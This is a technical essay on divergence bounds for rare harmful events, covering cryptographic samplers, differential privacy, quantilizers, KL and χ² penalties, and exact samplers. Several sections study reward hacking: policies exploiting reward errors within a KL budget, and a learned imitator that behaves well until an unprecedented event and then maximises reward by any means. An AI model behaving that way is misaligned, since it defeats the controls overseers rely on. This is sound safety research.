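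The expanded journal version by Bai, Lepoint and colleagues (2017) works out the savings for a signature scheme called BLISS. Each signature takes 1,024 draws from a discrete Gaussian, and each draw takes about 20 flips of biased coins. The program keeps the biases in a table, rounded to p bits, so each bias has a relative error of up to 2⁻ᵖ. These are the values of p at which the rounding costs at most one bit of security:

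| Proof based on | BLISS-IV (192-bit security) | BLISS-I (128-bit security) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV | 192 | 128 |
| KL | 97 | 65 |
| Max-divergence, 2⁴² signatures | 57 | 57 |
| Max-divergence, 2⁵⁰ signatures | 65 | 65 |
| Max-divergence, 2⁶⁴ signatures | 79 | 79 |

With TV, the errors of all the coin flips add up, and the total must stay below the attacker's chance of success. With max-divergence, Q coin flips change that chance by a factor of at most (1 + 2⁻ᵖ)^Q, which stays below 2 once p slightly exceeds log₂ Q. The required p therefore depends on how many signatures the attacker can collect rather than on the security level. That number has practical limits. Bai and colleagues estimate that a signer running continuously on a single 3.4 GHz processor would need more than 17 years to produce 2⁴² signatures.

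KL gives a good result here, despite being so weak for rare events, because the proof first makes the event common. It reruns the attacker with fresh keys until the chance of at least one forgery is 0.63, and only then applies Pinsker's inequality. The reruns may use as many as 2^λ coin flips, where λ is the security level. But the KL divergence of a single flip is proportional to the square of the relative error, which is about 2^(−2p), so p only has to be slightly more than λ/2 to keep the divergence per flip below 2^(−λ). A verifier could use the same trick by considering 1/τ independent draws at once, but would need a KL divergence per draw well below τ.

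### How much precision a sampler needs

*f-Divergences in Statistical Security Proofs* (Prest, 2021) surveys these arguments, including Prest's 2017 result, which uses a high but finite order α. Suppose every probability under q is within a relative error δ of its value under π. Then D_α(q‖π) is at most about αδ²/2. The error is squared because both distributions sum to one, so the positive and negative errors cancel to first order. Over N draws, the bound becomes Nαδ²/2, which stays small if δ is well below 1/√(Nα). The max-divergence bound grows like Nδ instead, which requires δ to be below 1/N.

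His recommended order is twice the security level, or 512 for 256-bit security. With 2⁶⁴ draws and δ = 2⁻³⁷, the total divergence is

2⁶⁴ × 512 × 2⁻⁷⁴ / 2 = 0.25.

If the ideal scheme limits the probability of forgery to 2⁻²⁵⁷, Hölder's bound limits it to about 2⁻²⁵⁶·¹ for the real program, so the approximation reduces security by less than one bit. Standard double-precision floating-point numbers have 53 bits of precision, more than enough for a relative error of 2⁻³⁷. A TV proof would require about 256 bits. By his analysis, the more complicated samplers in schemes such as Falcon need 61 bits, compared with earlier estimates of 150.

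A Rényi proof also allows narrower noise, which makes forgery harder. For Falcon with 2⁶⁴ signatures, Prest puts the gain over a TV proof at about 30 bits of security.

Real programs cut off the tail of the Gaussian, and the direction of the ratio makes this safe. With 2⁶⁴ draws, removing a probability of 2⁻⁶⁵ from each multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most 1.65. A TV proof at 128-bit security would allow removing only about 2⁻¹⁹² per draw. The truncated program is another cut-out sampler, but here the cut is harmless because the program never produces the missing outcomes.

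The same survey by Prest gives an example where the TV distance is large. RSA encryption needs large random primes, and a popular generator picks a random odd number and keeps adding 2 until it reaches a prime. Primes that follow a long gap come up too often. Prest quotes a TV distance from the uniform distribution that tends to 0.86 as the primes get longer. But under suitable conditions the largest density ratio q/π stays below a constant, so a scheme that is secure with uniform primes is still secure with these.

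### Where the order and the number of draws matter

Falcon is one of the signature schemes that NIST, the US standards agency, selected in 2022 to resist attacks by quantum computers. Gajland, Janneck and Kiltz (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Falcon* that the standard TV proof fails for this scheme. One step of the proof replaces hash values, which should be uniform, with simulated ones whose TV distance from uniform can be as large as 2⁻³⁴.

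A Rényi argument can handle an error of this size, but only for a limited number of draws. An attacker may request up to 2⁶⁴ signatures and compute around 2⁹⁶ hash values on their own. The total divergence is acceptable over 2⁶⁴ draws but far too large over 2⁹⁶, so Gajland and colleagues simulate only the hash values that belong to signatures, plus one that they have to guess.

They also optimise the order. For N draws at a security level of λ, the loss in bits is at most

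N · D_α/ln 2 + λ/α.

The first term grows with α and the second shrinks. For the larger version of Falcon, the order 2λ would lose 60 bits of security, and the best order only 16. The proof requires small changes to the scheme, which the forthcoming standard now includes. A sharper analysis in *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Falcon-type Signatures* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since eliminated the loss for ordinary forgeries. A poor Rényi bound can therefore result from a loose proof rather than a weak scheme.

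Researchers are also building the choice of Rényi order into basic tools such as the smoothing parameter of a lattice. This parameter is roughly the smallest width at which Gaussian noise, wrapped around the lattice, becomes nearly uniform. Its traditional definition requires closeness at every point, which Ling, Luzzi and Yan (2025), in *The Rényi Smoothing Parameter and Its Applications in Lattice-Based Cryptography*, consider stricter than many applications need. Definitions based on the L1 distance are looser, but their additive error is a problem when a proof must preserve small probabilities. The new parameter uses a Rényi divergence, whose order can be adjusted to set a requirement between these two.

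Wider noise means larger keys and signatures. In the smoothing arguments that Bai and colleagues consider, a TV proof in n dimensions needs a width proportional to √(λ + log n), while a constant bound on the density ratio needs a width proportional to only √(log n).

### Why distinguishing is different

Forgery is a search problem, in which the attacker has to find something and almost always fails. The standard for encryption is usually based on a guessing problem, in which the attacker sees one of two messages in encrypted form and guesses which it was. A random guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the difference between two probabilities that are both close to one half.

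TV suits this case because if each probability changes by at most ε, the advantage changes by at most 2ε. A relative bound is much less useful. Suppose the attacker answers "message one" with probability 0.5 for either message under π. Even if the density ratio is at most 1.1, one of these probabilities can be 0.55 under q while the other stays at 0.5, which raises the advantage from 0 to 0.05.

Bai and colleagues found an exception, which they call public sampleability. Suppose the encrypted message depends on a hidden parameter, and q and π differ only in how they draw it. Suppose also that anyone who holds one encrypted message can generate fresh encryptions of both messages with the same parameter. One can then run the attacker many times and measure its advantage for that parameter. Drawing a parameter for which the attacker does well is now an ordinary event, so the Rényi inequality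 applies to its probability.

In the exceptional case, the number of runs grows like 64/a² for an attacker with advantage a, or about 2⁴⁶ for a = 2⁻²⁰. With a max-divergence of ln K, the proof guarantees an advantage of only a²/(8K) in the other setting.

A safety specification can run into the same difficulty if it limits the increase in harm over some baseline. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.01 without the AI system and the specification allows an increase of 10⁻⁶. A 10% relative error in either probability is about a thousand times the permitted increase. A relative error bound works when the harm itself is rare, but measuring a small difference between two much larger probabilities requires an additive error that is small compared with the difference.

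### Publishing one person's record

Differential privacy protects the people whose records go into a published statistic or a trained model. Take two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M and M′ be the distributions of the published result for each. Pure ε-differential privacy requires

M(A) ≤ e^ε · M′(A)

for every event A and every such pair of datasets. The two datasets can swap roles, so this is a bound of ε on the infinity-distance. It means that no result, however unlikely, can be much more probable because of what one person's record contains. Approximate differential privacy adds δ to the right-hand side, which gives the mixed form discussed earlier.

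The extra δ permits some very bad mechanisms. Here is one:

1. For each person in the dataset, flip a coin that lands heads with probability δ.
2. If it lands heads, publish that person's complete record.
3. Otherwise publish nothing about them.

If we use the same coin flips for both datasets, the published results can differ only if the coin lands heads for the one person whose record differs, which happens with probability δ. By the coupling definition, the TV between M and M′ is at most δ, so the mechanism satisfies approximate privacy with ε = 0, the best possible value. With a million people and δ = 10⁻⁶, it publishes one complete record on average and has about a 63% chance of publishing at least one.

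Dwork and Roth's textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), therefore warns against a δ of around one over the number of people and recommends one that shrinks faster than any inverse power of that number. For a million people, δ = 10⁻⁹ would reduce the chance that the mechanism publishes anyone's record to about one in a thousand. As with a harm threshold, a small ε does not compensate for a large δ.

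Making δ much smaller often raises ε only slightly. Suppose one person can change a published total by at most 1, and the publisher adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. The Rényi divergence between M and M′ is then α/50 at every order α. Converting this into the mixed form, with the best order for each δ, gives ε = 1.07 for δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1.31 for δ = 10⁻⁹, so ε rises by about 22% when δ is a thousand times smaller.

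This mechanism can have the same δ as the one that uses coin flips to publish records, where δ is the probability of a complete leak. With normal noise, δ is instead the small probability that the result reveals somewhat more than ε allows.

Rényi differential privacy distinguishes the two cases. *Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities*, a 2025 paper on the privacy of learning algorithms, defines it as a bound on the Rényi divergence, at a chosen order above 1, between the outputs for any two neighbouring datasets. Normal noise meets such a bound, but the coin-flip mechanism has infinite divergence at every order because it can publish a record under M that has zero probability under M′.

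These proofs are possible because the publisher chooses the noise and knows its density. The publisher must also limit how much one person can change the result, for example by capping every contribution. If the noise comes from an approximate sampler with a TV guarantee, the sampler's error adds to δ. This is one reason privacy researchers have developed samplers with max-divergence guarantees.

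### Drawing from the best actions of a trusted policy

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, by which an AI system chooses its actions. Suppose we have a trusted policy T, perhaps one that imitates careful people, and its probability of causing harm, T(E), is acceptably low. We want a policy P that earns more reward without causing much more harm. We don't know P(E), so we need a bound on the ratio P/T.

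Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a method that provides this bound by construction. Instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated utility, a quantilizer ranks the actions that T might take and draws at random from the best fraction φ of them, weighted by their probability under T. (Taylor writes q for this fraction, which has nothing to do with the output distribution q.) Each action in the best fraction becomes 1/φ times as likely as under T, and all the others get probability zero. So

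P(E) ≤ T(E)/φ

for every event, and the expected value of any non-negative cost rises at most 1/φ-fold. With φ = 0.01 and T(E) = 10⁻⁹, the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁷. This holds even if the estimate of utility is so bad that it ranks every harmful action in the top one per cent.

Taylor also proves that a quantilizer is optimal when we know that T has an acceptable expected cost but not which actions are costly. All the cost could come from a single action, so to guarantee that P's expected cost is at most 1/φ times T's, the density ratio of P to T must be at most 1/φ everywhere. Among the policies that satisfy this limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility because it raises the ratio to the limit on the best actions.

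A common way to improve a language model's answers is to generate N of them and keep the one with the highest score. This has almost the same guarantee, because the chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the N is harmful, which has probability at most N · T(E).

Neither method works well when applied to one step at a time. A quantilizer with φ = 0.5 at each of 30 steps can multiply the probability of harm by as much as 2³⁰, or about a billion. Ranking whole plans and applying the factor once is much better. However, the limit also applies equally to good behaviour. If T finds a brilliant plan only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with φ = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten thousand.

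### What a KL penalty permits

Developers who train language models with human feedback usually add a KL penalty instead. The system's objective is its reward minus a multiple of KL(P‖T). The arguments are in the right order, but KL is the weakest divergence in the family. A quantilizer with φ = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100 = 4.6 from T and a χ² divergence of at most 99. If we know only one of these values, and T(E) is 10⁻⁹, the worst cases are very different:

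| What we know about P | Largest possible P(E) |
| --- | --- |
| Density ratio P/T at most 100 | 10⁻⁷ |
| χ² divergence at most 99 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| KL divergence at most 4.6 | 0.25 |

The optimiser may well find these bad cases, because it favours whatever increases the reward most for a given amount of KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study when this happens. They model the measured reward as the true utility plus an error, and examine how the utility changes as the policy optimises the sum.

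The answer depends on how often T produces very large errors. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of the utility, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high utility. If they have a heavy tail, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with a tiny KL divergence from T but no more utility than T.

For example, suppose that under T the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³, for x of at least 1. If P moves a probability of 10⁻⁵ to outcomes with an error above 10⁸, which have a probability of 10⁻²⁴ under T, the average reward rises by more than 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. With larger errors, the same gain requires an even smaller KL divergence, because the divergence depends only on the logarithm of the probability ratio.

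Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and the results were consistent with light tails. Their theorem is therefore a warning about rewards from other sources, not evidence that KL penalties had already failed in this way. Even with light-tailed errors, a harm that the reward ignores or mildly favours can still become much more likely within the KL budget, as in the table.

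### When the trusted policy is itself a prediction

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, describe a different failure. In practice, T is usually a model that has learned to predict what trusted people would do. They analyse an idealised version of such a model, a Bayesian mixture over all the computer programs that could have produced the people's past behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs.

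One of these programs behaves like the trusted people until some unprecedented event happens, and then maximises the reward by any means. Past data can't be evidence against it, because the event has never happened. If the program has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives every course of action at least w times the probability that the program gives it. The KL divergence from the mixture of a policy that follows the program is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long the policy runs. If describing the event and the reward adds 30 bits to the program, the bound rises by roughly 21 nats, or about 0.002 per action over 10,000 actions. To start maximising the reward, the agent only has to bring about something unprecedented, which is usually easy.

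A stricter divergence would not solve this, because the max-divergence of the same policy from the mixture is also at most ln(1/w). A quantilizer based on the mixture limits the probability of harm to 1/φ times the mixture's harm probability, but that probability may be about w even if the trusted people would never cause the harm. A Bayesian mixture gives reasonable weight to everything the trusted people might do, but it can also give some weight to harmful actions they would never take.

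To test whether this could matter in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation with a simulated student. They rewarded it according to how positive the student's replies sounded and limited its total KL divergence from the original model. The trained teacher tended to adopt simple behaviour, such as giving empty replies. This is much milder than the failure in the theorem, but they thought the systems of the time were too weak to show that failure.

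Their alternative is "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The system asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability is never above the true one, so a limit on KL relative to this cautious version also holds relative to the trusted people. Bengio and colleagues' harm bound uses the same idea, and both methods need accurate posterior weights to keep the true model in the set.

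### χ² penalties

A χ² penalty uses the square of the density ratio instead of its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, shifting the same probability of 10⁻⁵ produces a χ² divergence of about 10¹⁴. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the average of any quantity can change by at most its standard deviation under T times √χ². The error in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so raising its average by 1,000 would require a χ² of at least 1.3 million. If the error had infinite variance under T, this bound would not limit the change in its average.

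Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, build on this inequality. They assume that the measured reward and the true reward have a correlation ρ under the trusted policy. If P improves the measured reward by g, in units of its standard deviation under T, then the true reward improves by at least

(g − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

of its own standard deviations. With ρ = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. With χ² = 4 and the same g, it may get worse. The divergence here compares how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action in it, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only their choices of action. In four realistic settings, including training with human feedback, the χ² penalty was better at preventing the system from exploiting flaws in the measured reward.

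Two other results from 2025 concern errors in learned rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a χ² term to a standard method of training on human comparisons (*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*). They prove that the result is good whenever the data cover some good policy well, even if they don't cover every policy the optimiser might consider. Huang, Block and colleagues study the method that keeps the best of N answers (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*). When the scores are inaccurate, its results eventually get worse as N grows, but a χ²-based selection rule avoids this.

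These theorems bound averages, and a rare harm may barely change an average. Suppose the measured reward has a standard deviation of 1, the true reward is the same except for a loss of 1,000 if E happens, and T(E) = 10⁻⁹. The correlation between the two rewards is about 0.9995. With a χ² of 99, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound limits the average loss from the harm to about 0.3 standard deviations, which looks tolerable. But P(E) can be 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, 310 times a threshold of 10⁻⁶. To guarantee that P(E) is at most 10⁻⁶, χ² would have to be below about 0.001, and P could then hardly differ from T. Limiting the density ratio P/T to 1,000 would give the same guarantee.

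### What each proof has to know

All of these methods start from a distribution under which the bad event is already rare, but they get their bounds on the ratio from different knowledge:

| Method | What it gains | What the proof has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rényi proofs for signatures | Ordinary computer arithmetic, narrower noise | The relative error of each probability, a limit on the number of draws, the security of the ideal scheme |
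| Pure or Rényi privacy | No small chance of a complete leak | The density of the noise, a limit on one person's influence |
| Quantilizers | A limit on harm without a definition of harm | How to draw from the trusted policy, and a bound on its harm probability |
| χ² penalties | A limit on the loss in average reward | The divergence itself, and a variance or correlation under the trusted policy |

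Cryptographers and privacy researchers can write down both densities and compare them. A quantilizer doesn't need a formula for either policy, because selecting from the best fraction φ of actions can't raise any probability by more than a factor of 1/φ. Someone who samples from a posterior usually has neither advantage. The normalising sum of π is too large to compute, and the output distribution of a Markov chain after a million steps rarely has a usable formula, so the bound has to come from a theorem about the sampler.

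## Samplers proved accurate in relative terms

Some samplers have a proved bound on π/q, and a few have no error. All require knowledge that may be hard to obtain for a posterior over world models.

### Exact samplers

Rejection sampling is the simplest exact method. Suppose we can draw from some proposal distribution g, and can compute a weight w(x) that is proportional to π(x). For a posterior, g could be the prior and w(x) the prior times the likelihood. Suppose we also know a constant C such that w(x) ≤ C·g(x) at every x. Then:

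1. Draw x from g.
2. Accept it with probability w(x)/(C·g(x)).
3. If it is rejected, start again.

An accepted draw has exactly the distribution π, and the method doesn't require the sum that normalises w. However, rejected proposals waste computation. When g is the prior, the acceptance rate is the average likelihood divided by the maximum likelihood. For a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior, after 50 heads in 100 tosses, this rate is 0.124, so an accepted draw takes about eight proposals. Drawing the biases of twenty such coins together takes about 10¹⁸ proposals. We could sample independent coins one at a time, but the parameters of a realistic posterior depend on each other.

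The same constant gives a relative bound without any sampling. The density ratio π/g is at most one over the acceptance rate, so in the one-coin example, no event is more than about eight times as likely under the posterior as under the prior.

C must be at least w/g at every outcome. If C is set to the largest value of w/g among some trial draws from g, w/g may still be a thousand times larger somewhere in E, where g rarely proposes anything. Accepted draws then land there about a thousand times too rarely, and nothing in the output shows the error.

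Coupling from the past, which Propp and Wilson introduced in 1996, doesn't need such a constant. If a Markov chain with long-run distribution π had been running forever, its state at time 0 would be an exact draw from π. We don't know where this hypothetical chain was at time −T, but we can run a copy from every possible state at that time, all with the same random numbers. If the copies have merged by time 0, the hypothetical chain must be in the merged state too, so that state is an exact draw. If they haven't merged, we go back to time −2T and reuse the old random numbers for the last T steps.

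Running 2¹⁰⁰ copies is impossible, but the method is practical when the states have an order that the update rule preserves, as in some physical models of magnets. Every other copy then stays between the ones started from the highest and lowest states, so running those two is enough.

The user doesn't need to know in advance how long the chain takes to converge. If π has two clusters and the chain almost never crosses between them, the copies don't merge and the algorithm keeps running, which is much better for a safety claim than returning a wrong answer that looks right.

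The method is easy to get wrong, for example by running the copies forward from time 0 and stopping when they meet. Suppose a chain has two states, A and B. From B it always moves to A, and from A it moves to either state with probability one half, so in the long run it spends a third of its time in B. If we start a copy in each state and run both forward with a shared coin, they always meet in A. If B is the harm event, the samples never include it, even though its probability is one third.

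Impatience also causes an error. Suppose a user abandons slow runs, which happens with probability φ, and keeps the rest. The slow runs may be the ones that would have ended in E, so the most we can say is

π(E) ≤ (1 − φ)·q(E) + φ ≤ q(E) + φ.

Abandoning one run in a thousand therefore reintroduces an additive error of 10⁻³. Rejection sampling avoids this error because the number of proposals is independent of the accepted value.

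### Strong stationary times

A chain that stops after a fixed number of steps can also have a relative guarantee. The most direct way to prove one is to use Aldous and Diaconis's strong stationary times, which bound the separation distance.

If the earlier chain, which replaces one random bit with a fair coin toss at each step, has 40 bits instead of 100, its separation after 400 steps is at most 40 × (39/40)⁴⁰⁰, or 0.0016. So π(E) ≤ 1.002 · q(E) for every event E, even a single state, which has probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or 9.1 × 10⁻¹³, under π.

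The eigenvalues of this chain bound its TV distance from π after 400 steps by 0.00013. That bound alone would allow the same single state to have a probability of 0.00013, over a hundred million times its true value.

Anyone running this chain can see when it has picked every bit at least once. Stopping then, instead of at step 400, gives an exact draw after 171 steps on average.

The proof works because a fair coin toss doesn't depend on the other bits. A sampler for a posterior usually redraws one parameter given the current values of the others, so its state can still depend on the start after it has redrawn every parameter once. A cruder argument covers some of these cases. If a single step from any state gives every state at least β times its weight under π, we can treat each step as an exact draw from π with probability β. The separation after t steps is then at most (1 − β)ᵗ. With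 β = 0.01, it falls below 1% after 459 steps. But someone has to prove that β holds for every pair of states, just as rejection sampling needs a proof that C holds over the whole space.

### Accuracy from every starting point

Kook and Zhang rely on a theorem that converts TV accuracy into relative accuracy for reversible chains. They take it from Rudolf and think the idea may go back to Markov himself. It has two conditions:

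- Wherever the chain starts, its distribution after n steps is within TV d of π.
- The actual run starts from a distribution μ with μ(x)/π(x) ≤ M at every x.

The output q then satisfies |q(y)/π(y) − 1| ≤ M·d at every outcome y. Kook and Zhang write the constant slightly differently, but the two versions agree for M = 2.

The proof is short. Let p(x,y) be the probability that the chain goes from x to y in n steps, so that q(y) is the sum of μ(x)·p(x,y) over all x. Reversibility means that π(x)·p(x,y) = π(y)·p(y,x). Substituting this gives

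q(y)/π(y) = Σ p(y,x) · μ(x)/π(x),

where the sum is again over x. The right-hand side is the average of the starting ratio μ/π over the places where a run from y ends up. If such a run ended exactly according to π, the average would be the sum of μ(x), which is 1. In fact it ends within TV d of π. Since μ/π lies between 0 and M, its average can differ from 1 by at most M·d.

With M = 2 and d = 0.05, q(y)/π(y) is between 0.9 and 1.1 at every outcome. Summing over the outcomes in E gives π(E) ≤ q(E)/0.9, whether E has probability 0.1 or 10⁻³⁰. The earlier result for reversible chains put no limit on the starting ratio, but it needed twice as many steps and bounded q(y)/π(y) on only one side.

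As in that result, TV accuracy from a single starting point would not be enough. The formula for the ratio at a harmful outcome y involves runs that begin at y, so the first condition has to cover those runs.

Suppose E has probability 10⁻³ under π. At each step, a chain inside E leaves with probability 0.01, and by reversibility a chain outside enters with probability 1.001 × 10⁻⁵. After each step, its position is a fresh draw from π within whichever side it is on. Here is how a run that starts outside E compares with the worst start:

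| Steps | TV, starting outside E | TV, worst start | q(E)/π(E), starting outside E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00099 | 0.989 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.00037 | 0.365 | 0.63 |
| 298 | 0.00005 | 0.0498 | 0.95 |

After one step, the run started outside E has a TV error below 10⁻³, but its probability of harm is a hundred times too small. The TV error from the worst starting point reaches 0.05 after 298 steps, when the harm probability is correct to within 5%. The number of steps depends on how long the chain takes to leave E, and nobody can learn that time from draws that never enter E.

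### Converting a TV guarantee into a ratio

Mangoubi and Vishnoi take a sampler that has only a TV guarantee and modify its output. Their target lives on a convex body that contains a ball of radius r around the origin and fits inside a ball of radius R. Its log-density changes by at most L per unit of distance. For some small number Δ, the converter works as follows:

1. Draw a point from the TV-accurate sampler.
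2. Add a random displacement, uniform in a ball of radius Δr.
3. Divide the result by 1 − Δ, which moves it slightly outwards.
4. If the point is in the body, output it with probability one half and stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.
5. After a preset number of attempts, give up and output a uniform draw from the ball of radius r.

The relative accuracy comes mostly from step 2. After this step, the density at a point z is the probability that the original sampler gives to the ball of radius Δr around z, divided by the volume of that ball. A TV error of δ can change this probability by at most δ, so the relative error is small everywhere if every such ball has a probability much larger than δ under π.

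This fails at the edge of the body. At a corner of a ten-dimensional cube, only 1/1,024 of the small ball centered there lies inside the cube, so the smoothed density is about a thousand times too low, however small Δ is. Step 3 solves this because any point that ends up in the body after the stretching was originally far enough from the edge for its whole ball to lie inside.

The coin toss in step 4 keeps the running time from revealing private data. Step 5 adds very little relative error, because the number of attempts is independent of the accepted point and the chance of reaching this step is tiny compared with the probability of the ball of radius r under π.

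For an infinity-distance of ε, the TV error δ of the original sampler has to be at most of order

ε · (R(d ln(R/r) + LR)² / (εr))⁻ᵈ · e^(−LR).

For a uniform target with R/r = 2 and ε = 0.1, the required TV error δ is about 1.5 × 10⁻³¹ in d = 10 dimensions and about 10⁻⁴⁹⁹ in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants. Such small errors are more feasible than they look, because the computation a good TV sampler needs grows only with a power of ln(1/δ). This logarithm is 71 in the ten-dimensional case, compared with 7 for δ = 10⁻³.

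For a uniform target on a body with m flat faces, Mangoubi and Vishnoi's full algorithm takes on the order of m²d⁴ steps, up to logarithms. Earlier algorithms with infinity-distance guarantees walked on a grid whose spacing had to shrink with ε, and the best general bound was on the order of d¹⁰/ε² steps. Kook and Zhang estimate that adding the converter to the best TV sampler for general convex bodies would take at least d⁵ queries, each testing whether a point is in the body.

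The converter is useful for privacy proofs, which need the ratio bound to hold for all events, however rare. A verifier with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ doesn't need the converter, because a sampler with a TV error of 10⁻³¹ already guarantees π(E) ≤ q(E) + 10⁻³¹.

### The proximal sampler

Kook, Vempala and Zhang (2026), in *In-and-Out*, describe a sampler for the uniform distribution on a convex body that needs no smoothing or stretching. From the current point x, it takes two steps:

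1. Draw y from a normal distribution centred at x, with a small variance h in every direction. This y may be outside the body.
2. Draw candidates from a normal distribution centred at y, with the same variance, until one is inside the body. That candidate is the next x.

This leaves the uniform distribution unchanged because both steps draw exactly from the conditional distributions of the same joint distribution, in which x is uniform on the body and y is x plus normal noise. Step 1 draws y given x, and step 2 draws x given y.

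The method is also called the proximal sampler. Kook and colleagues prove that D_α(q‖π) shrinks by a factor of at least (1 + h/c)^(1/α) per iteration. Here c is the target's log-Sobolev constant, which is large if bottlenecks slow the spread of heat through the body. The number of iterations needed is proportional to α, so this argument doesn't work for α = ∞.

Kook and Zhang reach this result through the theorem about starting points. A single starting point has an infinite density ratio to π, but after one iteration the ratio is at most 2^(d/2) · e^(5D²/h) if the body fits inside a ball of radius D. For a cube of side 2 in 100 dimensions, D is 10. With h = 10⁻⁴, the bound has over two million digits. The KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this bound, about 5 × 10⁶, and it then shrinks exponentially. So the number of iterations depends on the logarithm of that logarithm, which is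 about 15.

Reaching a TV of 0.05 from the tip of a narrow corner could still take an enormous number of candidates. This doesn't affect the theorem, because its condition concerns only completed iterations and no real run has to start there. The ball walk, an older sampler, proposes a point in a small ball and stays put if the point is outside. Its rejected proposals count as steps, so it may need exponentially many steps from the tip of a cone, and the same proof would give a much worse bound.

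Real runs need a warm start, with a small M. For the 100-dimensional cube, starting from a uniform draw in the unit ball would give an M of about 5 × 10⁶⁹. Kook and Zhang therefore sample from a series of normal distributions, each cut off at the edge of the body, with variances that grow from 1/d. Each distribution's density is at most 1.65 times the next one's, and the sampler's output at each stage has at most twice the density of that stage's target, so M never exceeds 3.3 after the first stage. In 100 dimensions, raising the variance to 1 takes 463 stages. More stages, with growing steps, then lead to the uniform distribution.

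For a body that isn't too elongated, the algorithm makes on the order of d³ · log⁸(1/(ηε)) queries in total, where η is its failure probability. With d = 100 and η = ε = 10⁻³, d³ is a million and the logarithmic factor is over a billion, before any unstated constants. These are worst-case bounds, so actual runs may need far fewer queries.

### Runs that the sampler abandons

Step 2 of the proximal sampler can take a very long time if y is far outside the body, and the average number of candidates is infinite even when x is exactly uniform. Let ℓ(y) be the probability that a candidate drawn around y lands inside the body. The density of y is then proportional to ℓ(y), and the average number of candidates needed at y is 1/ℓ(y). The product of the two is constant, so its integral over all of space, which gives the overall average, is infinite. The sampler therefore stops and returns a failure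 after N candidates, with N chosen so that a whole run fails with probability at most η.

Kook and colleagues show that discarding failed runs changes the weights of the paths, since a path that strays far from the body is more likely to fail. Kook and Zhang were therefore wrong to remark that the successful runs still have the correct distribution. Kook and colleagues also prove that discarding failed runs can raise the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of 1/(1 − η). This is enough for their theorems, which bound the output relative to the target.

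A certificate of safety needs a limit on how far the discarding can lower the probability of E. By the same argument as for impatient users, the sampler without a cap gives E a probability of at most q(E) + η. The failure probability therefore does return as an additive term. Kook and Zhang's full algorithm also discards up to ε/3 of the body at the start, which gives

π(E) ≤ (q(E) + η)/(1 − ε/3) + ε/3.

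The cube is an example where the cap destroys the relative bound. In 100 dimensions, one iteration from an exactly uniform point can output a corner only if y was near that corner, where a candidate lands inside the cube with an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even with N = 10¹⁸, the output's density at the corner is less than 10⁻¹² of the target's. This wouldn't matter for a threshold of 10⁻⁶, because the regions right at the corners are so small, but I know of no theorem that limits the loss to such negligible regions for every convex body.

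One remedy is to make η and ε very small, since the computation required depends on their logarithms. Going from 10⁻³ for both to η = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 3 × 10⁻⁷ multiplies the logarithmic factor by about 670. A verifier can then certify a threshold of 10⁻⁶ if q(E) is just under 8 × 10⁻⁷. But with η and ε this small, the guarantee is hardly better for the verifier than a TV bound of the same size.

The verifier can also count every failed run as harmful. The probability that a run ends in harm or failure is at least the harm probability of the sampler without a cap, so the verifier can estimate this upper bound from the runs and doesn't need a theoretical η. Restarting after a failure without counting it is the wrong approach. Kook and colleagues analyse a version that does this, with η set to a fixed fraction of ε, so for ε = 0.01 the additive term would be over 0.001.

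### Log-concave targets

As Kook and colleagues recount, Kook and Vempala showed in 2025 that similar diffusion methods can sample from general log-concave distributions, not just uniform ones, with a max-divergence guarantee. These methods need on the order of d² · max(R², 1) queries, up to logarithmic factors, where R² is now the average squared distance from the mean.

A second 2025 paper by Kook and Vempala reduces the computation needed to produce a good start by replacing the bound on the largest starting ratio with a bound on a Rényi divergence of moderate order. For a d-dimensional target with variance 1 in every direction, the computation falls from about d³ to about d^2.75, a reduction of roughly a factor of three in 100 dimensions.

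Like Kook and Vempala's unified bound from 2026, these guarantees are upper bounds on q/π, not on π/q. Better algorithms will probably still need some assumption about the shape of π.

### Unbounded and multi-peaked targets

The theorem about starting points doesn't apply to the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, because the process can start arbitrarily far from zero. Kook and Zhang note that the time needed from a point x grows like ln|x|. Getting within 0.05 of the stationary distribution in TV takes about 4 units of time from x = 6 and about 9 from x = 1,000.

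If we know how fast the tails of π fall, we can truncate the target, which adds a term to the error. For a one-dimensional standard normal truncated at ±7, that term is only 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Without a proved tail bound, we can't know how much probability the truncation removes.

Separate peaks cause more trouble. Suppose π is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −m and m. A chain that moves in small steps takes time of order e^(m²/2) to cross between them, which is about 3 × 10⁵ for m = 5 and 5 × 10²¹ for m = 10. The chain needs at least about that long to be accurate from every starting point. A posterior over theories can easily have this shape if very different theories explain the data equally well and the theories in between explain it badly.

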